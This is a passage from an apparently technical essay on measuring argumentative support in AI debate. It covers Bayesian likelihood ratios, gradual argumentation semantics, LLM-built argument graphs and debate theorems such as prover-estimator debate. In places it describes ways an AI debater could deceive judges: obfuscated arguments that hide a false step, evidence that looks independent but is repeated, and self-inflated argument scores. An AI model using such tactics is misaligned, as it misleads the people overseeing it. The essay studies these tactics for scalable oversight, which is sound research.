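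Participants or researchers supplied the probabilities in the experiments, but in a debate somebody has to estimate them. Critics such as the philosopher Douglas Walton object that most arguments do not allow such exact figures. Hahn and Oaksford reply in their 2006 paper that one can use a coarse scale or intervals, and that varying the numbers shows how much precision the problem requires. In the till case, C is more likely than not as long as the customer's ratio is above 1.5. If reasonable estimates run from 1 to 3, the probability of C runs from 0.40 to 0.67, and the record does not settle the matter. In a more one-sided debate, rough estimates would be enough.

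The prior raises a similar problem. Even odds seem neutral between two answers, but if the shop has three employees and each is equally likely to be the thief, the prior odds are 1 to 2, and the original ratios give C a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.57. Hahn and Oaksford discuss puzzles of this kind and point out that enough data will make the choice of prior unimportant, but a debate rarely provides that much. Reporting the weight of evidence without a prior is safer, since people with different priors can still agree on how strong the arguments are.

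Researchers could use language models to estimate the ratios with little effort. *BASIL* (2025), a method for studying sycophancy (models' tendency to agree with their users), asks a model for its prior, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its posterior. Researchers can then check whether the posterior follows from the other answers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families that had been trained only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem. But a model can be consistent with the theorem even if its estimates of the prior and the ratio are inaccurate.

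The estimates vary widely between models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of evidence about a hypothesis and measured in decibans how far each model moved towards the true outcome. A version of Qwen3 that answers without reasoning first moved furthest, by 4.37 decibans on average, and Claude Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39. From even odds, these shifts would give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.58. Yet Qwen3 also had the worst Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts, so moving further towards the truth did not mean forecasting better overall.

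The order of the evidence also affects models' judgements. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict over three rounds of evidence. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction dropped sharply. Under Bayes' theorem, the order does not affect the final probability, and even weak evidence of guilt should raise it slightly. The effect persisted when the researchers told the models to follow Bayesian updating. A program that asks a model for each likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios itself avoids part of this problem.

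*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies a method of this kind to forecasting. A language model estimates how well each new piece of evidence fits each possible outcome, given the earlier evidence, and a program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. The researchers hide the current probability from the model so it cannot influence the estimate. They describe the scores as stand-ins for likelihoods because the scores are not properly normalised probabilities.

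### The cost of exact inference

The till calculation needs three multiplications because it treats the items as independent. Without that assumption, a calculation may need a probability for every combination of true and false statements. The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, and 30 statements have over a billion. A Bayesian network reduces the work by linking each statement only to those it directly depends on. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* describes NormAN, a model of discussions between simulated people. NormAN represents arguments as pieces of evidence in such a network, and the network's conditional probabilities determine how relevant each piece is to the main claim and to the other evidence.

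Networks only partly solve the problem. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, notes that even basic Bayesian inference on networks of manageable size takes exponential time in general. It suggests weaker goals, such as probabilities that a checker with limited computing power could not distinguish from the exact ones. Exact calculation is still feasible for a short debate with few links, if the links are known.

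### Undetected dependence

Overlooking a link between pieces of evidence can cause a larger error than estimating a ratio badly. Suppose ten customers each report the cash bag, and each report has a ratio of 2. If the reports are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024. If nine of the customers are repeating the first one's story, the correct factor is 2. People are prone to this error too. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, reports that when 607 American adults were texted news headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days, repeated headlines seemed more true to them. A score that counts repeated evidence twice might therefore predict verdicts better than a correct score does, but be worse at finding the right answer.

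AISI lists the independence of evidence as an open research problem, and some proofs about debate assume that independent evidence exists. An AI system could make people overconfident by presenting many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source. Asking more judges may not help, because human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* partly corrects for overlapping evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, which reduces overconfidence. With a power of 0.5, the odds in the till case fall from 4/3 to about 1.15 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.54. But when the prior odds are even, using the same power for every item can't change which side is ahead. It would therefore not correct the case in which the customer merely repeats the code record, where the correct probability is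 0.40.

A better remedy is to estimate each item's ratio given the earlier items, but this works only if the estimator knows how the items are connected. AISI asks whether oversight methods such as debate could settle whether items are independent. In the till case, the defence could ask how the customer knew about the bag, and the two sides could debate the answer. Debate gives the defence a reason to look for shared sources, though it may not be able to find them. If one AI system supplied both the code record and the customer's story, it may be the only party able to tell that the story came from the record.

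## Can support be computed from a map of attacks and supports?

Estimating a likelihood ratio given everything said earlier requires already knowing how the items in a debate are connected. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI research, starts from these connections. Researchers draw each argument as a point and each attack or support as an arrow, then use a formula to calculate how strong each argument remains. In the till case, an arrow runs from item (b) to item (a), and the formula determines how much (b) reduces the strength of (a).

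### Attack graphs

Phan Minh Dung introduced the simplest version in a 1995 paper, *On the Acceptability of Arguments*. His graphs contain only arguments and attacks. Once the attacks are drawn, the content of the arguments is not used. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to compute the graph's grounded extension. This procedure first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then keeps adding arguments that the accepted ones defend until there are none left to add.

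When the till case is drawn this way, (b) attacks (a). Items (a) and (c) point to the clerk's guilt and (d) points to the clerk's innocence, so (a) and (d) attack each other, as do (c) and (d).

1. Only (b) has no attackers, so we accept (b).
2. We cannot accept (a), because (b) attacks it and nothing attacks (b).
3. We cannot accept (c) or (d) either. Each attacks the other, and (b) attacks neither of them.

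The grounded extension is therefore {b}, which leaves the customer and the colleague in deadlock. Now suppose a debater adds (e), a rota showing that the colleague was off work that day. (e) attacks (d) and has no attackers, so the first step accepts both (b) and (e). The second step accepts (c), because (e) attacks (d), the only attacker of (c). The procedure ends with {b, c, e}, and the record supports claim C. Recovering an argument by defeating its attacker is called reinstatement.

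Less cautious readings use the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Without the rota there are two, {b, c} and {b, d}. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* that one can accept an argument if it belongs to at least one such set or only if it belongs to all of them. The first rule accepts both the customer's sighting and the colleague's alibi, and the second accepts neither. A judge who has to choose a side needs to know which of the two is stronger, but Dung's graphs don't include that information.

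### Adding supports and base scores

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a set of attack links, a set of support links, and a function τ that gives each argument x a base score τ(x) between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. A gradual semantics is a formula that turns the base scores and links into a final strength σ(x) for each argument, also between 0 and 1.

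One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of x into one number and those of all its supporters into another:

v_a = 1 − ∏(1 − σ(y)) over all attackers y of x,

v_s = 1 − ∏(1 − σ(y)) over all supporters y of x.

With no attackers v_a is 0, and with no supporters v_s is 0. The final strength is then

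σ(x) = τ(x) − τ(x) × (v_a − v_s) if v_a ≥ v_s,

σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) × (v_s − v_a) if v_s > v_a.

So an argument moves from its base score towards 0 or 1 by a fraction equal to the gap between the two sides.

The quadratic energy formula adds strengths instead. It takes the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths, calls the result α, and sets E = α² / (1 + α²). Then

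σ(x) = (1 − E) × τ(x) if α ≤ 0,

σ(x) = E + (1 − E) × τ(x) if α > 0.

In the till graph, (a) and (c) support C, (d) attacks C, and (b) attacks (a). Let C have a neutral base score of 0.5, and let (a), (b), (c) and (d) have base scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Nothing attacks or supports (b), (c) or (d), so they keep their base scores.

Under DF-QuAD, (a) falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. The supporters of C have a combined strength of 1 − (0.68 × 0.5) = 0.66, and its one attacker has a strength of 0.7. The attack is stronger by 0.04, so C falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.48.

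Under quadratic energy, α for (a) is −0.6 and E is 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26, so (a) falls only to 0.59. For C, α is 0.59 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.39 and E is about 0.13, so C ends at 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5 = 0.57.

| Argument | Base score | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Clerk's code opened the till | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| (b) Three employees knew the code | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (c) Customer saw a cash bag | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
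| (d) Colleague's alibi | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C: the clerk took the money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

If S(A) is the final strength of C and S(B) is 1 minus that strength, then with the same graph and base scores, DF-QuAD predicts a verdict for the clerk and quadratic energy predicts a verdict against the clerk.

Two differences between the formulas produce this result. DF-QuAD reduces the strength of (a) more, and it gives less credit for a second supporter, since 0.32 and 0.5 combine to 0.66 instead of adding to 0.82. Removing either difference would reverse the DF-QuAD result. The supporters would beat the alibi with a combined strength of 0.79 if (a) had kept a strength of 0.59, or 0.82 if their current strengths were simply added.

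Quadratic energy gives the same 0.57 as the Bayesian calculation for the till case, but this is a coincidence, because base scores are not likelihood ratios and the results are not probabilities. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses such graphs to review metadata written by AI systems, calls its strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". A claim that scores 0.57 need not be true 57% of the time, and its distance from 0.5 is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same formula.

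The graphs' advantage over exact Bayesian inference is that they need less computation. If no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, a program can compute all the strengths in one pass, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Graphs with loops are harder because the strengths may never settle. Alfano and colleagues give an example in which one argument's strength alternates forever between 1 and 0.5. A debate record avoids loops if arguments can attack or support only what came before them.

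### What the formal properties rule out

Researchers try to choose between formulas by listing properties that a reasonable one should have. Alfano and colleagues compare formulas on twelve. Several of these matter for scoring debates:

- Stability: an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.
- Monotony: if x has no attackers that y lacks, has all of y's supporters and has at least as high a base score, then x ends up at least as strong as y.
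- Duality: attacks and supports count equally.
- Open-mindedness: enough evidence can move any argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

These properties rule out some formulas. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* acknowledges that its scoring rule violates stability. The rule gives every isolated argument a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, so an argument with a base score of 0 ends at 0.50. Without duality, the score could depend on whether the researcher put C or its denial at the centre of the graph. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy duality, so redrawing the till graph around the denial of C gives the denial scores of 0.52 and 0.43 respectively, each equal to 1 minus C's score under the same formula.

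Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve properties, while DF-QuAD fails five, including monotony and open-mindedness. The monotony failure presumably refers to a stricter version than the one above, which requires an extra supporter to make a difference. If the customer's sighting had a strength of 1, the combined support for C would already be 1, and a second customer would add nothing. Alibis, however many, could not bring C below 0.5 either, because v_a cannot exceed 1. If the sighting's strength were 0.95, alibis could bring C no lower than 0.48.

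Despite this apparent advantage, quadratic energy also gives an odd result in the till case. If the alibi had a strength of 1, as if a camera had filmed the clerk in the stockroom throughout, the two supporters would still outweigh it with a combined strength of 1.09, so C would stay just above 0.5. DF-QuAD would give C a strength of 0.33, which is more sensible when the alibi is conclusive.

Alfano and colleagues criticise quadratic energy for a different reason, which is that it can score a one-sided dispute and an almost evenly balanced one the same. If a claim has a base score of 1 and all its attackers and supporters have a strength of 1, it ends at 0.2 both with two attackers and no supporters and with 102 attackers and 100 supporters. They propose a modified formula that shrinks the net attack when total attack and total support are both large. For seven attackers and five supporters,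 one version gives 0.9 where the original gives 0.2. Both that version and the original satisfy all twelve properties.

The properties narrow the choice of formula but do not settle it. Monotony compares two arguments only when one is at least as well placed as the other in every respect, so it does not determine whether two moderate supporters outweigh one strong attacker. The till verdict depends on that comparison. Adding more properties could exclude more formulas, but each would need a justification, and people who disagree about the till case may well disagree about the property that decides it.

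The choice of formula matters more often when the debate is close. Alfano and colleagues score a small graph about AI and jobs, in which one strong argument attacks the claim and two weak ones support it. The claim scores 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a third formula, so it loses under all three. They report 0.62 for a fourth formula, which would reverse the outcome, but the equations they print for it give 0.35.

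### Graphs built by language models

Language models can now draw the graph and set the base scores. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called ArgLLM. A model writes arguments for and against a claim, and possibly further arguments for and against those. The same model then gives each argument a base score. Finally, DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim, and the program answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5. Anyone who disputes the result can change a score or add an argument and see how that affects the answer.

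Freedman and colleagues used the model's own scores partly for convenience. They point out that human ratings are expensive to collect and would probably vary widely for any one argument. They preferred to test the scores by whether they lead to correct answers. However, a debater that rated its own arguments would have an incentive to give them all a 1.

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses different models to write arguments and to rate them. Three small models, from Meta, Mistral and Microsoft, each write up to three arguments about a claim, and a program merges them into one graph. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rates each argument by choosing one of seven labels, from "uncertain" to "certain", which the program converts into evenly spaced base scores from 0.05 to 0.95. As with ratings from 1 to 5, equal steps between scores may not reflect equal differences in certainty.

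Another option is to ask a model for a score and then raise or lower it according to how predictable the argument's wording was to the model, given the debate so far. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) does this and reports a more meaningful spread of scores over ten debates, but that does not mean the scores are more accurate. The adjustment may also penalise strong evidence, which is often surprising. If nobody had mentioned the stockroom before, the colleague's alibi would be hard to predict and would lose points. A more direct approach is to learn the scores from claims with known answers. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a model through the DF-QuAD formula.

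ArgLLM and MArgE request each argument as either a support or an attack, so the links are known in advance. In an existing debate, the links have to be inferred from the text. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Coders with expertise in EU politics marked each pair as attack, support or neither. They agreed on 76.6% of pairs, with Cohen's kappa between coders ranging from 0.30 to 0.54. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final labels on 74% of pairs. This is close to the rate of agreement between the coders, so better models may not improve it much.

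Misreading a single link can change the verdict. A reader could easily take (b), that three employees knew the code, as an attack on C rather than on (a), because (b) does help the clerk. DF-QuAD would then give C a score of 0.51 instead of 0.48, which reverses its verdict, and quadratic energy would give exactly 0.50 instead of 0.57.

Duplicate arguments can also distort the result. If a debater presents the customer's sighting twice in different words, and the program records it as two supporters, DF-QuAD raises C from 0.48 to 0.57. MArgE can merge arguments of similar meaning, but this would discard evidence when two witnesses independently say the same thing. The graph has no link for "comes from the same source", so scores computed from it can be wrong for the same reason as a Bayesian calculation that treats dependent evidence as independent.

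### Accuracy on claims with known truth

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set targets common misconceptions, one requires several steps of reasoning, and one is medical. The table gives results for graphs with a single layer of arguments. "Claim at 0.5" means the claim started from a neutral base score, and "claim rated" means a model also judged how likely the claim was to be true. Ng and colleagues took the ArgLLM figures from the original paper, and they are for Mistral-7B.

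| Method | Misconceptions | Multi-step | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM, claim at 0.5 | 65% | 58% | 50% |
| ArgLLM, claim rated | 76% | 62% | 53% |
| MArgE, claim at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| MArgE, claim rated | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

When the claim is rated, MArgE slightly beats GPT-4o mini on two of the three sets. But across all the versions tested, letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. That rating is the model's own opinion of the answer, like a judge's prior, so a support measure has to leave it out. The relevant accuracies are therefore those with the claim set at 0.5, which are between 58% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

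Even these figures may overstate how useful the arguments are. Two of the three models were prompted to decide whether the claim was likely to be true and then to write mostly arguments for that side. The number of arguments on each side therefore reflects how those models would have voted. In a debate with assigned sides, both debaters would argue as well as they could whatever the truth, so the number of arguments would no longer provide this information.

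In MArgE, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy were within 1.4 percentage points of each other when the claim started at 0.5, but DF-QuAD was three to six points ahead when GPT-4o mini rated the claim. Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve properties, yet it was no better at finding the truth and sometimes worse.

Ng and colleagues also ran debates in the style of Khan and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini as judge. When Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi-3 debated the misconceptions, the judge's accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on which model spoke first and which one argued the true side. MArgE reached 82% with the same two models. A graph score may be less sensitive to which debater is more skilful, although here it also used GPT-4o mini's assessment of each claim.

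### Do people reason as the formulas do?

A formula that is poor at finding the truth could still predict verdicts if judges weigh attacks and supports the same way. Iyad Rahwan and colleagues tested reinstatement in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010). Participants lost confidence in a conclusion when a counterargument appeared, and regained only some of it when a third argument defeated the counterargument. In Dung's graphs, a defended argument is accepted as fully as one that was never attacked.

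Gradual formulas can reproduce the partial recovery. Suppose someone answers (b) with an argument of strength 0.5, for instance that the other two employees may have been on holiday. DF-QuAD lowers (b) from 0.6 to 0.3, and (a) recovers from 0.32 to 0.56, short of its original 0.8. Under quadratic energy, (a) recovers from 0.59 to 0.65. The experiment therefore counts against yes-or-no acceptance but does not favour either formula.

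In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter had participants read dialogues, report how far they agreed with the statements and judge how the statements were related. According to the paper's subtitle, the results support "the need for bipolar and probabilistic approaches", which add support links and degrees of belief to Dung's graphs. Letting participants judge the relations matters for prediction because a judge who sees different links from the researcher may reach a different verdict, even when weighing the arguments exactly as the formula does.

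In a later paper, *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (2022), Srdjan Vesic, Bruno Yun and Predrag Teovanovic found that people's judgements fit the principles behind gradual formulas better when they could see the arguments drawn as a graph. Debate judges normally read a transcript, so results obtained with diagrams probably overstate how closely those judges would follow a formula.

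### Do language models rank arguments as QuAD does?

Language models often serve as judges in debate experiments, so the same question applies to them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, with QuAD, the formula that DF-QuAD later revised. It used debates that already had argument graphs. These were the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 shorter debates from the website Debatepedia, with about 13 arguments each. The models read the arguments as a numbered list without the links and ranked them by strength. The researchers then compared each ranking with the one QuAD computed from the graph.

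With a simple prompt, the average rank correlation was only 0.11 on both collections, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.46 on Debatepedia and 0.35 on the play when the prompt included three worked examples and an instruction to list the attacks and supports before ranking. Correlations with this prompt were lower for longer debates, at 0.43 for the shortest act and 0.33 and 0.28 for the two long ones. Prompts that helped models recover the links also tended to improve their rankings. These models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better.

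The order of the arguments should not matter to a judge who follows the graph. Sanayei and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 70B by shuffling the arguments while keeping every link intact. The correlation with QuAD fell in eleven of twelve comparisons. With the best prompt, it dropped from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently been using the order of the conversation to infer which argument replied to which.

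The average correlation also varied with an argument's length and its position in the debate. With the simple prompt on Debatepedia, it was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of the arguments and 0.11 for the second-longest quarter. By position, it ranged from 0.31 in the second quarter of the debate to −0.04 in the third. When the prompt included worked examples with explicit reasoning, the correlation barely varied with length (0.63 to 0.69) but still varied with position (0.41 to 0.72).

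The models may have judged well even where they agreed little with QuAD. The debates came without base scores, so Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument 0.5, which makes the QuAD ranking depend only on the links. On the till graph, QuAD would then rank C first and the code record last, with the three-employees point, the customer's sighting and the alibi tied in between. A judge who ranked the alibi above the customer's sighting because the colleague knows the clerk by sight would score lower on agreement for considering what the evidence says.

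## What do the theorems about debate require of the evidence?

A gradual formula scores any argument graph, however poor its arguments. Theorems about debate instead specify what an argument must be like for an honest debater to win with it and for a dishonest debater to lose. These conditions amount to a mathematical definition of a well-supported answer.

### How a weak judge settles a long computation

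The prime-counting debate is one case of the method that Irving and colleagues use to prove their result about PSPACE. A PSPACE problem can take exponentially many steps to solve, but the contents of the computer's memory at any one step are short enough to write down. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states the result and what the memory contains at the halfway point. As with the primes, Bob names the half he says is false, and they repeat this on that half. After 100 rounds, one step is left, and the judge checks whether it follows the rules of the computation.

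Alice wins if she is honest, because both halves of a true account are true, and loses if she is dishonest, because Bob can always name a false half. The judge only has to follow 100 rounds and check one step. A computation with polynomial memory can pass through at most exponentially many states before repeating, so a polynomial number of rounds is always enough.

The proof assumes that Alice knows what the memory contains after 2⁹⁹ steps and that Bob knows which half is false, though neither could find this out on a real computer. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the last step and that everyone agrees how the parts of the answer fit together. Under these assumptions every verdict is correct, so a support measure could not improve the verdicts.

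Similar assumptions make debate look even more powerful. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate and so cannot adjust its answers to fit. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long even to check.

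Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that the judge must inspect to decide correctly. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which come to 20 + 3 = 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰). For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In the circuit example, 23 bits are enough only because the proof assumes that Bob is all-powerful and would therefore have found any error.

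### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Barnes described the resulting problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range to dispute, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on.

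Both debaters can run the test and know that Alice is wrong, but winning no longer depends on being right, because Bob cannot tell where the error is. If one range in ten is false in each round, his chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million. He also cannot win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument.

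The problem also occurs outside number theory. Obfuscated arguments arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debate is likely to drift towards them in some settings. Such arguments could also score too highly on a support measure, because a rater who checked Alice's ranges one at a time would find nearly all of her claims true.

### Writing the argument out in full

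In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the same three researchers had avoided obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. An honest debater then needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the size of the problem. If an AI system wrote a long contract, for example, a person would need to check only a small, fixed number of sentences. The drawback is the length of the argument, since a debater defending a computer program would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

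The 2023 paper also covers judges whose answers to the same question may vary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version of the protocol. Alice estimates the probability of each step's outcome, and Bob stops the debate if he thinks an estimate is wrong. If the disputed step is a human judgment, the judge collects many answers and compares their average with Alice's estimate. The number of answers depends on K, which limits how strongly small changes in the judgments can affect the final result. Even with K = 1, the formula requires roughly 20 million answers. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but a fixed number of answers can still be very large. The answers must also be independent of each other, which is unlikely if one person answers repeatedly.

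### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps Alice's argument short and no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
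2. She breaks the claim into sub-claims. An agreed rule determines whether the claim is true, given which sub-claims are true.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on how the earlier ones turned out.
4. A program uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each sub-claim, then applies the rule to get a result for the claim.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
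6. Alice chooses which sub-claim to debate next.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The stakes rise each round so that exposing Bob late in the debate makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

These payoffs stop Bob from rejecting a claim while accepting the evidence for it. Suppose he gives the claim a probability of 0.3, and the rule makes it true if at least two of three sub-claims are true. If he then treats the sub-claims as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9, the claim comes out true 97% of the time. If Alice had said that 0.3 was too low, she would gain an average of 0.97 − 0.3 = 0.67 of the round's stake.

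The payoffs also make obfuscation unprofitable. Suppose exactly one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each one a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to 0.01, and her reward shrinks with it. Bob can also express his certainty that one of the ten is false, because his probabilities may depend on earlier outcomes. If the first nine come out true, he gives the tenth no chance of being true. If he had to give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true independently of the others, he would be conceding a 35% chance that Alice's whole argument was sound.

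Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. An honest Alice can secure a minimum payoff against any Bob if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable, a condition explained below. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If Alice must commit to a strategy before Bob responds, her best choice is therefore to answer nearly all questions correctly.

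The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In any single debate, the payoff is imperfectly correlated with who is right. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more grows eightfold with each added sub-claim, so ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob's strategy needs the correct answers at every step, so it shows that a good strategy exists but not how to train a system to find it.

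### Stability as a definition of good support

The 2025 version of the paper defines stability by comparing two sets of probabilities for the sub-claims, p and p′, that differ by less than ε on every sub-claim. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if, for every such p′,

|P(claim is true under p) − P(claim is true under p′)| < ρε.

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and the main theorem sets it to 1/2. Errors of up to ε in all the sub-claims at once must then change the probability of the conclusion by less than half of ε. The theorem applies this condition at the correct answers, where every probability is 0 or 1, but uncertain evidence illustrates it better:

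| Argument | Probability of conclusion | If one item falls to 0.5 | If every item falls by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of ten steps at 0.95, all needed | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Majority of eleven independent items at 0.8 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.966 |

Each step in the chain is more reliable than any item in the majority, but the chain is a much weaker argument. When every item falls by 0.05, the chain loses 0.25, five times the error in each step, while the majority loses about 0.023, less than half the error. The majority is therefore (0.05, 1/2)-stable and the chain is not.

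Being well supported in this sense is different from being probable. A chain of ten steps, each with probability 0.999, holds with probability 0.99, about the same as the majority's. But if each step's probability falls by 0.05, the chain's falls to 0.59. A single support score would not show this difference, so a measure could include stability alongside S(A) and S(B).

An honest debater needs a stable argument, because Bob can defeat a correct but unstable one by giving low probabilities to many of its steps. A false argument does badly on average whether or not it is stable. Alice's loss therefore does not show that her claim is false, since her argument may have been correct but unstable.

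To make fragile arguments stable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over several independent ones. They call a problem s-supported if, for every question that the judge would have to answer, there are s substitute questions that each satisfy

P(answer to the substitute is the correct answer to the original | answers to the others) ≥ 1 − ε/(4n),

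where n is the length of the problem. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, each substitute must give the right answer with probability 0.999975. A probability of 2/3 would also do if there were more substitutes to vote. The important part is the condition after the bar, which requires each substitute to be reliable whatever the answers to the others. If all eleven items in the table came from one source, the majority would be right 80% of the time instead of 98.8%.

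A false assumption of independence can make a wrong conclusion look stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that asking the judge more questions is not enough to verify s-supportedness.

A July 2026 revision of the paper reports an error in the original main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The old definition allowed even a tiny error in the sub-claims to change the conclusion by up to ρε. The new one requires that, for every ε, however small, errors of at most ε change the conclusion by at most ρε, and ρ is now usually greater than 1. The revision also drops s-supportedness. An honest Alice now secures a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds below the initial question. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096 of the final round's stake, so training may need thousands of debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

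### How easily errors can hide

The new condition is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a simpler protocol around it. Roughly, the sensitivity of an argument measures how easily someone can hide errors that would reverse its conclusion.

If all ten steps of an argument must be true, a single false step is enough to reverse the conclusion. A random check finds that step one time in ten, so the sensitivity is 10. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour. A random check of the papers she counts therefore finds a misreported one at least a quarter of the time, so the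 sensitivity is 4. If Alice says that only 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one misreported paper is enough to reverse the conclusion, and the sensitivity is 50.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice says which of her sub-claims are true, and Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. The judge decides the last one. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a false answer has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of losing each debate, so about 290 debates expose a false answer with 99% probability. Checking every branch of a three-level argument in which each claim has 99 sub-claims would take almost a million judgments.

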